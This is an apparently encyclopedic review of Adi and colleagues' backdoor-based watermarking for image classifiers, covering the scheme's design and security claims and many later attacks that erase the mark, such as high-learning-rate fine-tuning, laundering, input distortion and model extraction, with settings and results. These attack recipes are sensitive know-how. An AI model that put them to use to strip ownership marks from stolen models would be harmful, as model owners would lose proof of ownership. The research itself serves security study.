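# Attacks on and critiques of Yossi Adi's backdoor-based model watermarking

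## How the backdoor watermark works and what its authors claimed

Backdoor-based watermarking is a method for proving who trained a neural network. The owner trains the network to give particular wrong answers to a small, secret set of images, and can later show that a suspected copy gives the same wrong answers. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, developed the method for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They claimed that the watermark barely reduces accuracy, that a thief cannot easily remove it, and that nobody else can use or imitate it to claim the model. Later researchers have tried to disprove most of these claims.

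### The ownership problem

Training a good classifier takes a lot of labelled data and computing time, but copying one takes neither. A company that sells trained models therefore risks customers passing them on. It could keep the model on its own servers and answer queries over the internet, but this does not suit every customer. *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property* (Baum, 2018), a blog post for lay readers, gives the examples of confidential medical data and cars without a connection.

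An ordinary digital signature does not help because it fails if even one bit of the signed file changes, and a thief can change a model's weights (the numbers set by training) without losing accuracy. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, usually on less data. Honest customers also fine-tune models, so a useful watermark has to survive it.

The owner also has to be able to read the mark. Some earlier schemes wrote a message into the model's weights, which an owner can check only with access to those weights (white-box access). A thief who runs a stolen model as a web service doesn't give the owner that access. The owner can check the backdoor mark with black-box access, which means only sending the model inputs and reading its outputs.

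### Planting the wrong answers

In machine learning, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger. It is normally a form of sabotage, in which someone trains a model to misclassify certain pictures and gives it to a victim. Large networks can hold a backdoor because they have far more weights than their task requires. Adi and colleagues used this spare capacity to watermark models for their owners.

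Adi and his co-authors collected 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and assigned each a random label. One was labeled "automobile". These images and their labels form the trigger set, and a model's watermark accuracy is the share of the images it classifies with their assigned labels. MPAI, a standards body, gives an example with a similar image whose assigned label is "truck". An unmarked network classifies the image as a frog with 10% confidence, while the marked network classifies it as a truck with 97% confidence.

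Networks train on small batches of images. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Adi and colleagues used batches of 100 images and added two trigger images to each. They also tried adding four and eight, but two worked best. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through the data takes 500 batches and shows the network each trigger image about ten times. Over the 60 passes of the original training, the network trains on each trigger image about 600 times and each ordinary image 60 times, which partly explains how it memorises labels that follow no pattern.

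The owner can embed the watermark by training the network from scratch on ordinary images and trigger images together, or by continuing to train a finished model with the trigger images added. The second method takes less computation. The choice of method turned out to have a large effect on how long the watermark lasts.

### Keys and verification

Matching answers prove little if the claimant can pick the images after seeing the model. Anyone could run a stranger's network on a hundred unusual pictures, record its answers and present the results as a trigger set. The owner therefore has to fix the trigger set beforehand without showing it to anyone. The owner can do this with a cryptographic commitment, which hides its content and prevents anyone from changing it later. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the content and the random string used to create it.

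The scheme consists of three algorithms.

1. KeyGen draws a trigger set and seals every image and every label in a commitment of its own. The trigger set together with the random strings is the marking key, which stays secret. The commitments are the verification key, which the owner publishes.
2. Mark trains the backdoor into the model.
3. Verify takes both keys and a suspect model. It first checks that every assigned label is wrong, then that the commitments open to the images and labels in the marking key. Last, it runs the model on the trigger images and accepts if the answers match the assigned labels on all but a share ε of them.

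The owner must publish the verification key before any dispute, for example on a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain. Otherwise, a false claimant could still construct a key to match a model they already have.

Verify reveals the trigger set to whoever runs it. Anyone who knows the trigger images can retrain the model on them and erase the mark, so the basic scheme depends on an honest judge. Adi and colleagues sketch two remedies. The owner can embed several trigger sets and use one for each proof, up to the number the model can hold without losing accuracy. Or the owner can open roughly half of the commitments to show that their labels are wrong, and use a zero-knowledge protocol for the rest. That protocol convinces a verifier that the answers match and reveals nothing else. They left an efficient version of it as an open problem.

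### The four properties and Theorem 1

The 2018 paper defines most of its security requirements for a watermark as games against an attacker with limited computing time. A scheme meets a requirement if every such attacker has only a negligible probability of winning the corresponding game.

*Functionality preservation* involves no attacker. It requires that a marked model be about as accurate as an unmarked one.

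*Unremovability* concerns a thief who has the marked model and the verification key and knows the algorithm. The thief wins by producing a model that is about as accurate but that Verify rejects. Training a new model from scratch or handing in a useless one should not count as a win, so Baum describes a scheme as secure if no attacker can get an almost equally accurate, unmarked model with much less computation than the original training took.

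*Unforgeability* concerns an attacker who has the marked model and the published commitments but not the marking key. The attacker wins by producing their own marking key that passes Verify against the owner's commitments. The conference slides by Baum, Pinkas and colleagues, also titled *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength*, make the stronger claim that the attacker fails even with trigger images and their labels, although the formal game gives the attacker no trigger images.

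*Non-trivial ownership* means that an attacker cannot make a universal key in advance that fits models the attacker has never seen. In the test for this property, the attacker must fix a complete pair of keys before anyone trains and marks the model. The attacker wins if Verify accepts those keys for that model.

Under Theorem 1, KeyGen, Mark and Verify form a watermarking scheme with the properties above, verifiable by an honest judge, if three conditions hold. First, the number of meaningful inputs must grow faster than any polynomial in the security parameter, which here also sets the size of the trigger set. Second, a commitment scheme must exist. Third, there must be a "strong" backdooring method, meaning one where independently drawn trigger sets almost never overlap and the backdoor is hard to remove. The authors call the assumption that removal is hard persistency.

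### The original experiments

Adi and colleagues tested the scheme on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. They used three datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and ImageNet (1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images).

The watermark barely changed test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the unmarked model reached 93.42%, the model marked from scratch 93.81%, and the model marked after training 93.65%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.01%, 73.67% and 73.62%. On ImageNet, the unmarked model reached 66.64% and the model marked from scratch 66.51%. These differences are too small and too inconsistent in direction to suggest that watermarking reduces accuracy. Every marked model gave the assigned label on all 100 trigger images, while the unmarked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models did so on 7, 1 and 0 of them.

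For unremovability they turned to fine-tuning, as the attack a thief would most likely try, and granted the attacker as much data and as many training passes as the owner had used. There were four variants:

- Fine-tune last layer (FTLL) updates only the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into labels.
- Fine-tune all layers (FTAL) updates everything.
- Retrain last layer (RTLL) replaces the output layer with random weights and trains that layer alone.
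- Retrain all layers (RTAL) also starts from a random output layer, but trains the whole network.

Models marked from scratch kept roughly the same watermark accuracy under all four fine-tuning variants. Models marked after training did no better under any variant and in some cases did much worse, with accuracy falling dramatically under RTAL on CIFAR-100. Baum presents this as an advantage, because a customer who adds a second mark to a purchased model adds a weak one, and the paper reports an ownership piracy experiment that supports this. But an honest owner who already has a finished, unmarked model cannot give it a durable mark without training it again. The result also covers only fine-tuning at the low learning rate the paper used, which later attackers changed.

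In the last experiments, Adi and his colleagues fine-tuned marked models for new tasks. A thief might do this to reuse what a network has learned, for example by fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier on STL-10, a related dataset with 5,000 labelled training images. Because the new task can have different labels, the researchers saved the original output layer and put it back before checking for the watermark. This step requires white-box access, while the scheme's usual check needs only black-box access. Watermark accuracy was 72% after transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, 62% from CIFAR-100 to STL-10, and 24% from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. After the transfer from ImageNet, the assigned label was among the model's five most likely answers for 52% of the trigger images. Watermark accuracy was 100% after fine-tuning on ImageNet itself.

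### How many matches are enough

Adi and colleagues call the results of the ImageNet transfer "still significant", given that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Their own Verify algorithm would reject that model and the other two transferred models. Verify tolerates a share of mismatches, ε, which also bounds a model's errors on ordinary inputs. The paper gives no value for ε, but a natural choice is the measured test error, which was about 6% for the CIFAR-10 model, 26% for CIFAR-100 and 33% for ImageNet. With 100 trigger images, Verify would then tolerate 6, 26 and 33 mismatches. The transferred models had 28, 38 and 76. The ImageNet model would fail at any permissible ε, because the proof requires ε to be below one half.

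Still, the authors were right that 24 matches mean something. Consider an unrelated model and a trigger set whose labels someone drew uniformly at random from k classes. Whatever answer the model gives to an image, the assigned label agrees with it with probability 1/k. The number of matches M in 100 images then follows the binomial distribution:

P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(100, j) · (1/k)^j · (1 − 1/k)^(100−j), summed over j from m to 100.

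A model can fail Verify by a wide margin and still carry overwhelming evidence of where it came from. With ten classes, an unrelated model makes ten matches on average and has about a 4% chance of making 16 or more. With 1,000 classes, it averages 0.1 matches, and the chance of 24 or more is about 10^-49. The transferred CIFAR-10 model's 72 matches are about as unlikely to occur by chance, and the CIFAR-100 model's 62 are far less likely.

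For this reason, later studies have replaced the strict rule with a much lower decision threshold, the watermark accuracy above which a model counts as watermarked. In *REFIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained ten unmarked models from different random starting points, measured how often they matched the trigger labels by accident, and set thresholds that none of the ten exceeded. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that none of the watermarking papers they surveyed, including Adi's, gave a method for choosing a threshold. They generated 100 random keys, tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, fitted a normal curve to the matches, and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would pass 5% of the time.

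| Original dataset | Classes | Unmarked model (Adi and colleagues) | After transfer (Adi and colleagues) | Threshold (Chen and colleagues) | Threshold (Lukas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7% | 72% | 20% | 15.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 62% | 10% | none given |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% | 24% | 3% (images reduced to 32×32 pixels) | 0.66% |

All three transferred models clear these thresholds easily. The CIFAR-10 threshold from Lukas and colleagues agrees well with the binomial calculation, since a model needs 16 matches to exceed it. Their ImageNet threshold is looser than it looks, because a normal curve fits such rare matches badly. It lies below one match in 100, so a single chance match is enough to exceed it, and an unrelated model has about a 9.5% probability of getting at least one.

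Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, still describe the criteria for the presence of a watermark as vague. They fed ten million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the model assigned 99.6% of them to one class and none to five of the ten classes. With this skew, a fixed key of 100 inputs whose labels are spread evenly over the classes nearly always gets close to ten matches, and they conclude that 14 matches are enough for a false-claim probability below 10^-7. If the labels are instead uniformly random, 14 or more matches occur about 12% of the time. The results differ because the first calculation fixes the labels and varies the inputs, while the second varies the labels. The binomial calculation holds despite the skew as long as the labels are random, but a claimant who knew the favoured class and could choose the labels would match almost every time.

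The threshold determines what counts as a successful attack. A thief who reduces a CIFAR-10 model's watermark accuracy from 100% to 30% has evaded Verify, but has failed by the standard of either later study. Low thresholds therefore make removal harder to demonstrate and let a false claimant succeed with fewer matches.

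## Experiments that erase the watermark by retraining the model

The 2018 fine-tuning tests gave the attacker plenty of data and training time but used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the owner's initial rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Later researchers also assumed a thief who has the weights but not the trigger set, and usually allowed much less data. This is more realistic, because a thief with the owner's whole training set could train a new model instead.

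### Raising the learning rate

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had failed only because its steps were too small. Networks tend to forget what they learned from old data when they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A thief's data contains no trigger images, so further training should make the network forget them.

To test this, they marked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models using Adi's method and fine-tuned all the layers, starting at a learning rate of 0.00001 and doubling it every 20 passes through the data. At a rate of 0.001, the models had barely changed. The effect became noticeable at around 0.005, and watermark accuracy became low only at higher rates. Test accuracy dropped after each doubling and recovered over the next 20 passes, but watermark accuracy kept falling because fine-tuning on the thief's data retrains the model on the ordinary task and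 not on the trigger labels.

A thief can choose a learning rate without knowing anything about the watermark. The initial rate should be high enough that the first steps clearly damage accuracy on ordinary images, but low enough that accuracy recovers by the end. Chen and colleagues typically started at about 0.05, reduced the rate by a tenth every 500 steps, and finished within about 20 passes. They counted a watermark as removed once watermark accuracy no longer exceeded their decision threshold for the dataset.

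The experiment tested Adi's from-scratch watermark, the stronger of Adi's two variants, in which the network learns the ordinary images and the trigger images together. Fine-tuning as in the earlier papers left watermark accuracy above 95%. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, with 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data, removed the watermark and left a model with 93.93% test accuracy, slightly above the marked model's 93.63%. The watermark's resistance to fine-tuning therefore depended on the learning rate.

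Chen and colleagues also pushed the watermark accuracy below their threshold when transferring a model to a new task, from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, where Adi's watermark accuracy had stayed at 72%. The model still reached 82.83% test accuracy, compared with 82.89% when they did not try to remove the watermark.

### Keeping accuracy with less data

Large steps also lower the model's accuracy on its ordinary task, and a small dataset cannot fully restore it. With 20% of the training data, basic fine-tuning reduced test accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues added two techniques to limit this loss.

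Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the ordinary task. The thief minimises

L(θ) = L_basic(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)², summed over all weights i.

Here L_basic is the usual training loss, θ_i* is the value of weight i in the stolen model, θ_i is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to weight i:

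F_i = E[(∂ log f_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²], evaluated at θ = θ*,

where x is an image, y is a label drawn from the stolen model's predicted probabilities for it, and f_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that label. If a small change in a weight alters the predictions a lot, F_i is large and the penalty holds that weight near its old value.

The technique's inventors wanted networks to remember all their earlier tasks, but a thief wants to preserve one task and erase another. The thief therefore calculates F_i from their own images, which include no trigger images. A weight that serves only to memorise the trigger set then gets a small F_i, so retraining can change it freely.

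The other technique adds unlabelled images, which are easy to collect, and uses the stolen model to label them. Chen and colleagues used either 100,000 unlabelled images from STL-10 or images from ImageNet32, a reduced-size version of ImageNet, with their labels removed. Many of the images show objects outside the classifier's categories, so their new labels can be meaningless, but training on these labels still helps the retrained model imitate the original. The thief keeps only the stolen model's top label for each image, because training on its full list of probabilities tended to preserve more of the watermark.

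The table gives test accuracy for Adi's scheme. The models in every column after the first have watermark accuracy at or below the threshold, and all of these but those in the last column used 20% of the labelled training data. For the CIFAR datasets, the figures with unlabelled images are from the better of the two image sources.

| Dataset | Marked model | New model trained from scratch | Basic fine-tuning | With weight consolidation | With unlabelled images | Unlabelled images only |
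|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.63% | 87.40% | 91.19% | 91.85% | 92.41% | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.37% | 56.72% | 68.55% | 69.91% | 71.02% | 66.79% |
| ImageNet32 (500 classes) | 60.04% | 42.53% | 53.05% | 54.64% | 55.92% | 51.68% |

On ImageNet32, combining both techniques raised accuracy to 57.04%, and to 59.12% with half of the labelled data. Removing the watermark therefore lowers accuracy when data is scarce, but the thief's model is still far more accurate than one trained only on the same labelled images.

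Instead of fine-tuning the stolen model, a thief can use it to label the extra images, then train a new network on them together with the 20% of labelled data. This gave 91.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 1.3 points below the best fine-tuned model. The gap was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.7 on ImageNet32, so reusing the stolen weights helps more on harder tasks.

When Chen and colleagues used only unlabelled images against Adi's scheme, the model's accuracy ended up 3.2 points below the original's on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 points below on CIFAR-100, although they state that unlabelled images alone can bring a model within 1% of the original on both datasets. Their claim holds on CIFAR-10 for two of the other three watermarks they tested.

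Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, object that tuning the attack's settings requires knowing the watermark type. The objection has some merit, since a thief without the trigger set cannot check whether the watermark is gone. But the best initial learning rates for Adi's watermark were 0.05 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10, 0.03 to 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.005 to 0.05 on ImageNet32, so 0.05 falls within all three ranges. The best penalty strength λ varied more, but a thief can tune it by watching test accuracy.

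Chen and colleagues also tried pruning, which deletes the neurons that respond least to ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pruned until its test accuracy fell to 90.72% still had 65% watermark accuracy. On CIFAR-100, watermark accuracy was still 71% after pruning had lowered test accuracy to 53.34%. Fine-tuning the pruned networks at the higher learning rate gave about the same results as fine-tuning unpruned ones.

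### Why a backdoor detector misses the trigger set

Because the watermark is a kind of backdoor, a thief might try the tools that defenders use against malicious backdoors. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a detector for the usual malicious kind, in which a small pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, makes the network give the same label to any picture containing it. In a network with such a backdoor, pushing pictures into the backdoor's label takes a much smaller change than pushing them into any other label.

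Neural Cleanse measures the size of this change for each label in turn. For a label y_t, it searches for a patch Δ and a mask m that minimise

loss(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|, over a set of clean images x.

The function A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ pastes the patch onto the image. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the patch covers that pixel, and |m| is the sum of those values. The first term favors a patch that makes the network f output y_t, and the second favors a small patch. The search adjusts λ to keep the patch effective on more than 99% of the images.

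The search produces one patch size per label. Wang and colleagues calculate the median size and a typical distance from it, equal to 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. They flag any label whose patch is smaller than the median by more than twice that distance. In a test on handwritten digits, the backdoor was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search recovered a patch of about 12 pixels in the same place. The defender can then paste the recovered patch onto ordinary images, label them correctly and retrain the network to ignore the patch.

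Adi's trigger set breaks the assumptions behind each of these steps. The trigger images share no patch, and nothing in the training teaches the network that part of a trigger image should change the label of an ordinary photograph. The outlier test assumes that most labels have no backdoor, but random assignment gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes about ten trigger images, so no class stands out. The retraining step needs a correct label for each image, and an abstract picture has none. Wang and colleagues classify a wrong label attached to a particular image as data poisoning, not as a backdoor.

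Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, ran an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model with Adi's watermark, then retrained the model to ignore the patches they recovered. The patches looked meaningless and resembled one another. Lu and colleagues concluded that no backdoor shortcut existed and that the search had found only patterns that fool CIFAR-10 classifiers in general. The retraining reduced test accuracy from 93.9% to 84.4%, but the watermark score was still 93.0 on a scale where 100 is an intact mark and 50 is the decision threshold.

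### Laundering and random erasing

In *Neural Network Laundering*, Aiken, Kim and Woo adapt Neural Cleanse for a thief who doesn't know what the watermark looks like. They assume a watermark is present, whatever the outlier test indicates. They paste the recovered patches onto their own images, find the neurons that respond much more strongly to patched images than to clean ones, and set those neurons' incoming weights to zero. They then retrain the network on the patched images with correct labels. Because some trigger images have no correct label, they also train on the recovered masks themselves, labeled as the class that appears least likely to contain a watermark.

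Aiken and his co-authors attacked both of Adi's variants on CIFAR-10, using 10.8% of the training data. Watermark accuracy dropped from 100% to 7% in both, below the 12% of an unmarked model. Test accuracy fell from 91.55% to 88.25% for the model marked after training, and from 91.85% to 84.73% for the model trained from scratch with the mark, a drop more than twice as large. They report that 0.6% of the data was also enough to remove either mark, with a greater loss of test accuracy, but that one image per class was not.

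Aiken and colleagues argue that a laundered model is worth having as long as it beats a new model trained on the same limited data. It isn't clear that the from-scratch result passes this test. Chen and colleagues' new models reached 87.40%, but with 20% of the data, about twice as much as Aiken used, and with different software and training settings. The recovered patches probably bear little relation to the trigger images, so the damage to the watermark may come mostly from the resets and the retraining. On ResNet-18, the attackers reset weights only in the second half of the network, because resetting the earlier layers hurt accuracy too much. They also reset its batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

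Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, tried to remove watermarks without recovering the trigger. They reasoned that most backdoor patterns cover part of a picture, so a network that can recognise partly covered pictures should ignore the patterns. For each training image they made ten copies, each with a random rectangle replaced by noise, and fine-tuned the network to label the copies correctly. They also penalised differences between the network's internal features for the damaged copies and those for the clean images.

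With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data, Liu and colleagues' three versions of the penalty reduced watermark accuracy from 100% to between 14% and 17%, and test accuracy from 91.69% to about 89%, in a model that had learned the watermark during its main training. This result is weaker evidence against Adi's scheme than it seems, because they used Adi's 100 abstract images but labelled them all "airplane". An unmarked model matches random labels about 10% of the time by chance, but its match rate with a single label depends on how often it classifies abstract images as airplanes. Aiken and colleagues saw this effect with another single-label trigger set, which an unmarked CIFAR-10 model sometimes matched more than 50% of the time during training.

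Liu and colleagues report that their method beat Chen's, but they tested Chen's only at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005 and with a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Their figures still support Chen's explanation. With 20% of the data, watermark accuracy fell from 100% at a learning rate of 0.001 to 35% at 0.003 and 22% at 0.005.

### Distorting the inputs

Guo and colleagues instead exploited the fact that a network recognises memorised trigger images less robustly than ordinary ones. Their attack distorts every picture before the model classifies it. It enlarges the picture to 160×160 pixels, replaces the pixels in some rows and columns with the median of their neighbours, and then shifts, rotates and warps the picture slightly before shrinking it again. The thief also fine-tunes the stolen model for ten passes on 25,000 distorted images, which the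 model labels itself.

On CIFAR-10 models marked from scratch, distortion alone reduced watermark accuracy from 100% to 6%, but it also reduced test accuracy from 92% to 82%. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 images raised test accuracy to 89%, with watermark accuracy at 4%. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 images instead gave 87% test accuracy and 8% watermark accuracy. On CIFAR-100 models, the full attack reduced watermark accuracy to zero and left test accuracy at 73% or 69%, depending on the source of the images, compared with 73% before the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on unlabelled images left CIFAR-10 watermark accuracy at about 70%. Because the distortion is random, Guo and colleagues ran each test five times and reported the lowest watermark accuracy. This favours the attack, although they state that the averages support the same conclusion.

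The thief needs no labelled data for this attack but must control the model's inputs, as the operator of a web service does. An owner who expects the attack can add distorted copies of the trigger images when embedding the watermark. When the owner used the same type of distortion as the thief, watermark accuracy stayed at 99% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100. When the owner used simple rotations, it stayed at 73% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100, still far above the thresholds. Guo and colleagues did not test a thief who adapts to this defence.

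### The attacks compared on 1,000 images

Differences in data, software and thresholds make these results hard to compare. Lu and colleagues ran several of the attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, or 2% of the training set. They embedded Adi's watermark during training and added their own attack, Dehydra.

Dehydra tries to reconstruct whole trigger images from the stolen weights. For each class, it starts with 250 random images and adjusts them until the network assigns them to that class. It also pushes them to match the averages and variances that the network's batch normalisation layers store from training. Since every training batch included trigger images, those statistics should contain traces of them. The thief sets aside the reconstructions that look most like ordinary data to the network, then retrains the network to give the rest an unlikely label.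 For Adi's watermark, the reconstructions showed some of the colourful fringes of the original abstract images.

Lu and colleagues rescale watermark accuracy w using the decision threshold θ. Their score is 0.5 + (w − θ) / (2(1 − θ)), printed as a percentage. The last column below gives the approximate value of w for each score, assuming θ = 15%, the value Lukas and colleagues found for CIFAR-10.

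| Attack | Test accuracy (93.9% before) | Rescaled score (removed if below 50) | Approximate watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at a high learning rate | 85.0% | 56.3 | 26% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 85.4% | 59.8 | 32% |
| Fine-tuning with added "lure" images | 89.4% | 52.2 | 19% |
| Laundering | 87.0% | 69.7 | 48% |
| Dehydra | 86.0% | 49.3 | 14% |

Fine-tuning with a strong penalty on large weights reduced test accuracy to 55.4% and still left the score at 73.8. Only Dehydra removed the watermark, by a margin of less than one point on the rescaled scale. Fine-tuning with lure images, which are meant to divert the network from the watermark, nearly removed it too and reduced accuracy by 3.4 points less than Dehydra did. Laundering did much worse than Aiken and colleagues had reported, even though they had used less data.

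A model with 86% accuracy is still valuable to someone who has only 1,000 images. In tests on three other watermarks, Lu and colleagues trained new models on the stolen model's outputs for that many images, and the new models were less than 50% accurate.

Dehydra failed to remove Adi's mark in harder settings. When it used 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images instead of labelled CIFAR-10 images, the mark still scored 59.8 and the model's test accuracy was 80.4%. Of the ten watermarks tested, only Adi's survived. On a CIFAR-100 model, Adi's mark scored 60.3 after the attack, so the paper's claim that Dehydra erases all ten watermarks does not extend to Adi's scheme on that dataset.

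## Copying the model, and studies that compare many attacks

Chen and colleagues retrained stolen networks and also trained new ones on images that the stolen model had labelled. This second attack, called model extraction, needs only black-box access, so it also threatens owners who never release their weights. The new network inherits no weights from the old one, so the watermark can carry over only through the labels.

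### Why a copy need not learn the secret answers

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the trigger images as outliers, separate from the images the model normally handles. For example, a model's answers to photographs of cats and trucks don't imply that one particular abstract picture should be labelled "automobile". A thief who queries the model only with normal images therefore copies only its normal behaviour, not the watermark.

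If a marked model classified every ordinary image correctly, its answers would be the true labels, and a copy trained on those answers would be no different from an honestly trained network. Any trace of the watermark in the copy must therefore come from the marked model's mistakes. One study tested this by copying a marked model repeatedly during its training. As the marked model became more accurate, its copies kept less of the watermark.

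This reasoning assumes that the thief sees only the model's top answer. A model that also returns a probability for every class reveals more, since those numbers can differ from an unmarked model's even when the top answer is right. Distillation uses more of this information. Engineers developed it to compress a large "teacher" network into a small "student", which trains on softened probabilities:

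p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all classes j.

Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for class i. A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. Lukas and colleagues classify distillation as a white-box attack because it uses the raw scores. Chen and colleagues had found that training on full probabilities tended to preserve more of a watermark, but in Lukas and colleagues' tests, distillation did about as well as other forms of extraction.

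### Copying by queries, and a faster attack on the weights

Shafieinejad and colleagues tested a thief who has unlabelled images of the kind the model classifies and sees only the model's top answer for each. They attacked three types of backdoor watermark, including Adi's abstract images. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they gave half of the training images to the owner and half to the thief. On CIFAR-100 this split would have lowered accuracy by 10 points, so they let the two sets overlap. The thief used the same network design as the owner, which the researchers expected to help the watermark transfer. The attack took between 20,000 and 50,000 queries.

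The second attack needs the weights but is faster. It starts from the stolen network and trains it briefly with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights in every layer. The penalty discourages overfitting, which the network needs in order to memorise exceptions. It also lowers test accuracy, so the thief then fine-tunes the network on images that the marked model has labelled.

The results for abstract images were as follows. The white-box times are those needed to match the accuracy of the query-only copy.

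| Dataset | Test accuracy lost by the copy | Watermark accuracy of the copy | Owner's training time | Query-only attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 points | 8.6% | 2.6 min | 5 min | 2.1 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 points | 20% | 112 min | 158 min | 33 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2 points | 1% | 203 min | 177 min | 10 min |

On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the copies match the trigger labels no more often than chance. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker because the copy matches 20 of 100 trigger labels. Shafieinejad and colleagues define full removal as a return to chance level, here 10%, and an unrelated model would reach 20 matches only about once in 500 tries. The copy would evade the original Verify algorithm and just meet Chen's limit of 20%, but it would exceed the 15% threshold that Lukas and colleagues use. The CIFAR-100 result is weak for a different reason, which is that the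 thief could query images from the owner's training set, on which a model's answers are usually close to the true labels.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the query-only attack took longer than the owner's training, so it saves the thief labelling work but not computing time. The white-box attack saves both, though it saves less computing time if the thief wants a more accurate model. In an earlier version of the paper, Shafieinejad and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 to 0.9 points by running the white-box attack for 190 minutes, compared with 112 minutes for the owner's training.

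The researchers also helped the attacker in the white-box experiments by stopping the regularisation when watermark accuracy had fallen to 10%. A real thief would have to guess when to stop, or use a tool that can tell marked models from unmarked ones.

Shafieinejad and colleagues built such a detector. They trained ten marked and ten unmarked networks, fed each 10,000 test images, and recorded the activity of the last convolutional layer. They then trained another network to distinguish marked from unmarked models using samples of these recordings. Because a thief may not have the owner's data, they trained the detector on one dataset and usually tested it on another, using CIFAR-10 and ten-class portions of CIFAR-100.

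For abstract images, the detector was right 74% of the time on average, ranging from 60% to 87%, where guessing would give 50%. That is too unreliable for a stopping rule, and it does not support the paper's statement that the attack "fully distinguishes" marked models. The perfect scores in the earlier version came from logo and noise watermarks on MNIST. Undetectability is also not one of the four properties Adi and his co-authors claimed.

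### Eleven schemes under one rule

Lukas and colleagues ran many attacks against eleven watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it brings watermark accuracy below the decision threshold and reduces test accuracy by no more than five percentage points. The attacker knows which scheme the owner uses but not its settings.

A badly configured scheme can look weaker than it is, so the researchers let both the model's owner and the attacker choose their settings. They tried several settings for each scheme and each attack, and scored every pairing as zero if the attack failed and as the copy's test accuracy if it succeeded. The owner then chose the setting that minimized the attacker's best score. For Adi's scheme, the owner could choose between two learning rates for embedding the watermark.

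No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered test accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the remaining one.

The most effective attack was a variant of extraction that starts from a public network instead of random weights. Lukas and colleagues took a network that Google had trained on Open Images, a large photo collection, replaced its output layer, and trained it for five passes over images labelled by the watermarked model. This attack, called transfer learning, removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10. No single attack removed all eleven on ImageNet, but transfer learning combined with label smoothing did so on both datasets. Label smoothing mixes each predicted label with a uniform distribution over the classes, which makes the network less confident.

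Training an ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost $43 at cloud prices. Transfer learning, which starts from a public network, took 23 hours and cost about $10. Lukas and colleagues conclude that computing costs are unlikely to deter anyone. But a person with correctly labelled images could start from the same network and save the same 77 hours, so the stolen model contributes only its labels.

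For Adi's scheme, the individual attacks gave these results:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (a new network trained on the model's probabilities) | removed | removed |
| Retraining with a different network design | removed | removed |
| Transfer learning | removed | removed |
| Regularisation, then fine-tuning | removed | removed |
| Weight shifting, then fine-tuning | removed | survived |
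| Neural Cleanse, with retraining to ignore the recovered patch | survived | survived |
| Feature permutation | survived | survived |
| Blurring the inputs with a Gaussian filter | survived | survived |
| Knockoff Nets (a new network trained on images from another domain) | survived | survived, but no accurate copy |

Surviving some of these attacks is little evidence that Adi's mark is robust. Feature permutation reorders a network's neurons without changing any output, so it cannot affect a watermark that the owner reads from outputs. It was designed to attack a scheme that stores its message inside the network. Although one form of blurring failed, Lukas and colleagues report that another, input smoothing, could defeat Adi's mark on CIFAR-10, as could input reconstruction, which compresses each picture and rebuilds it. Neither requires retraining the stolen model, which fits their finding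 that the fastest successful attack on Adi's mark there took almost no time.

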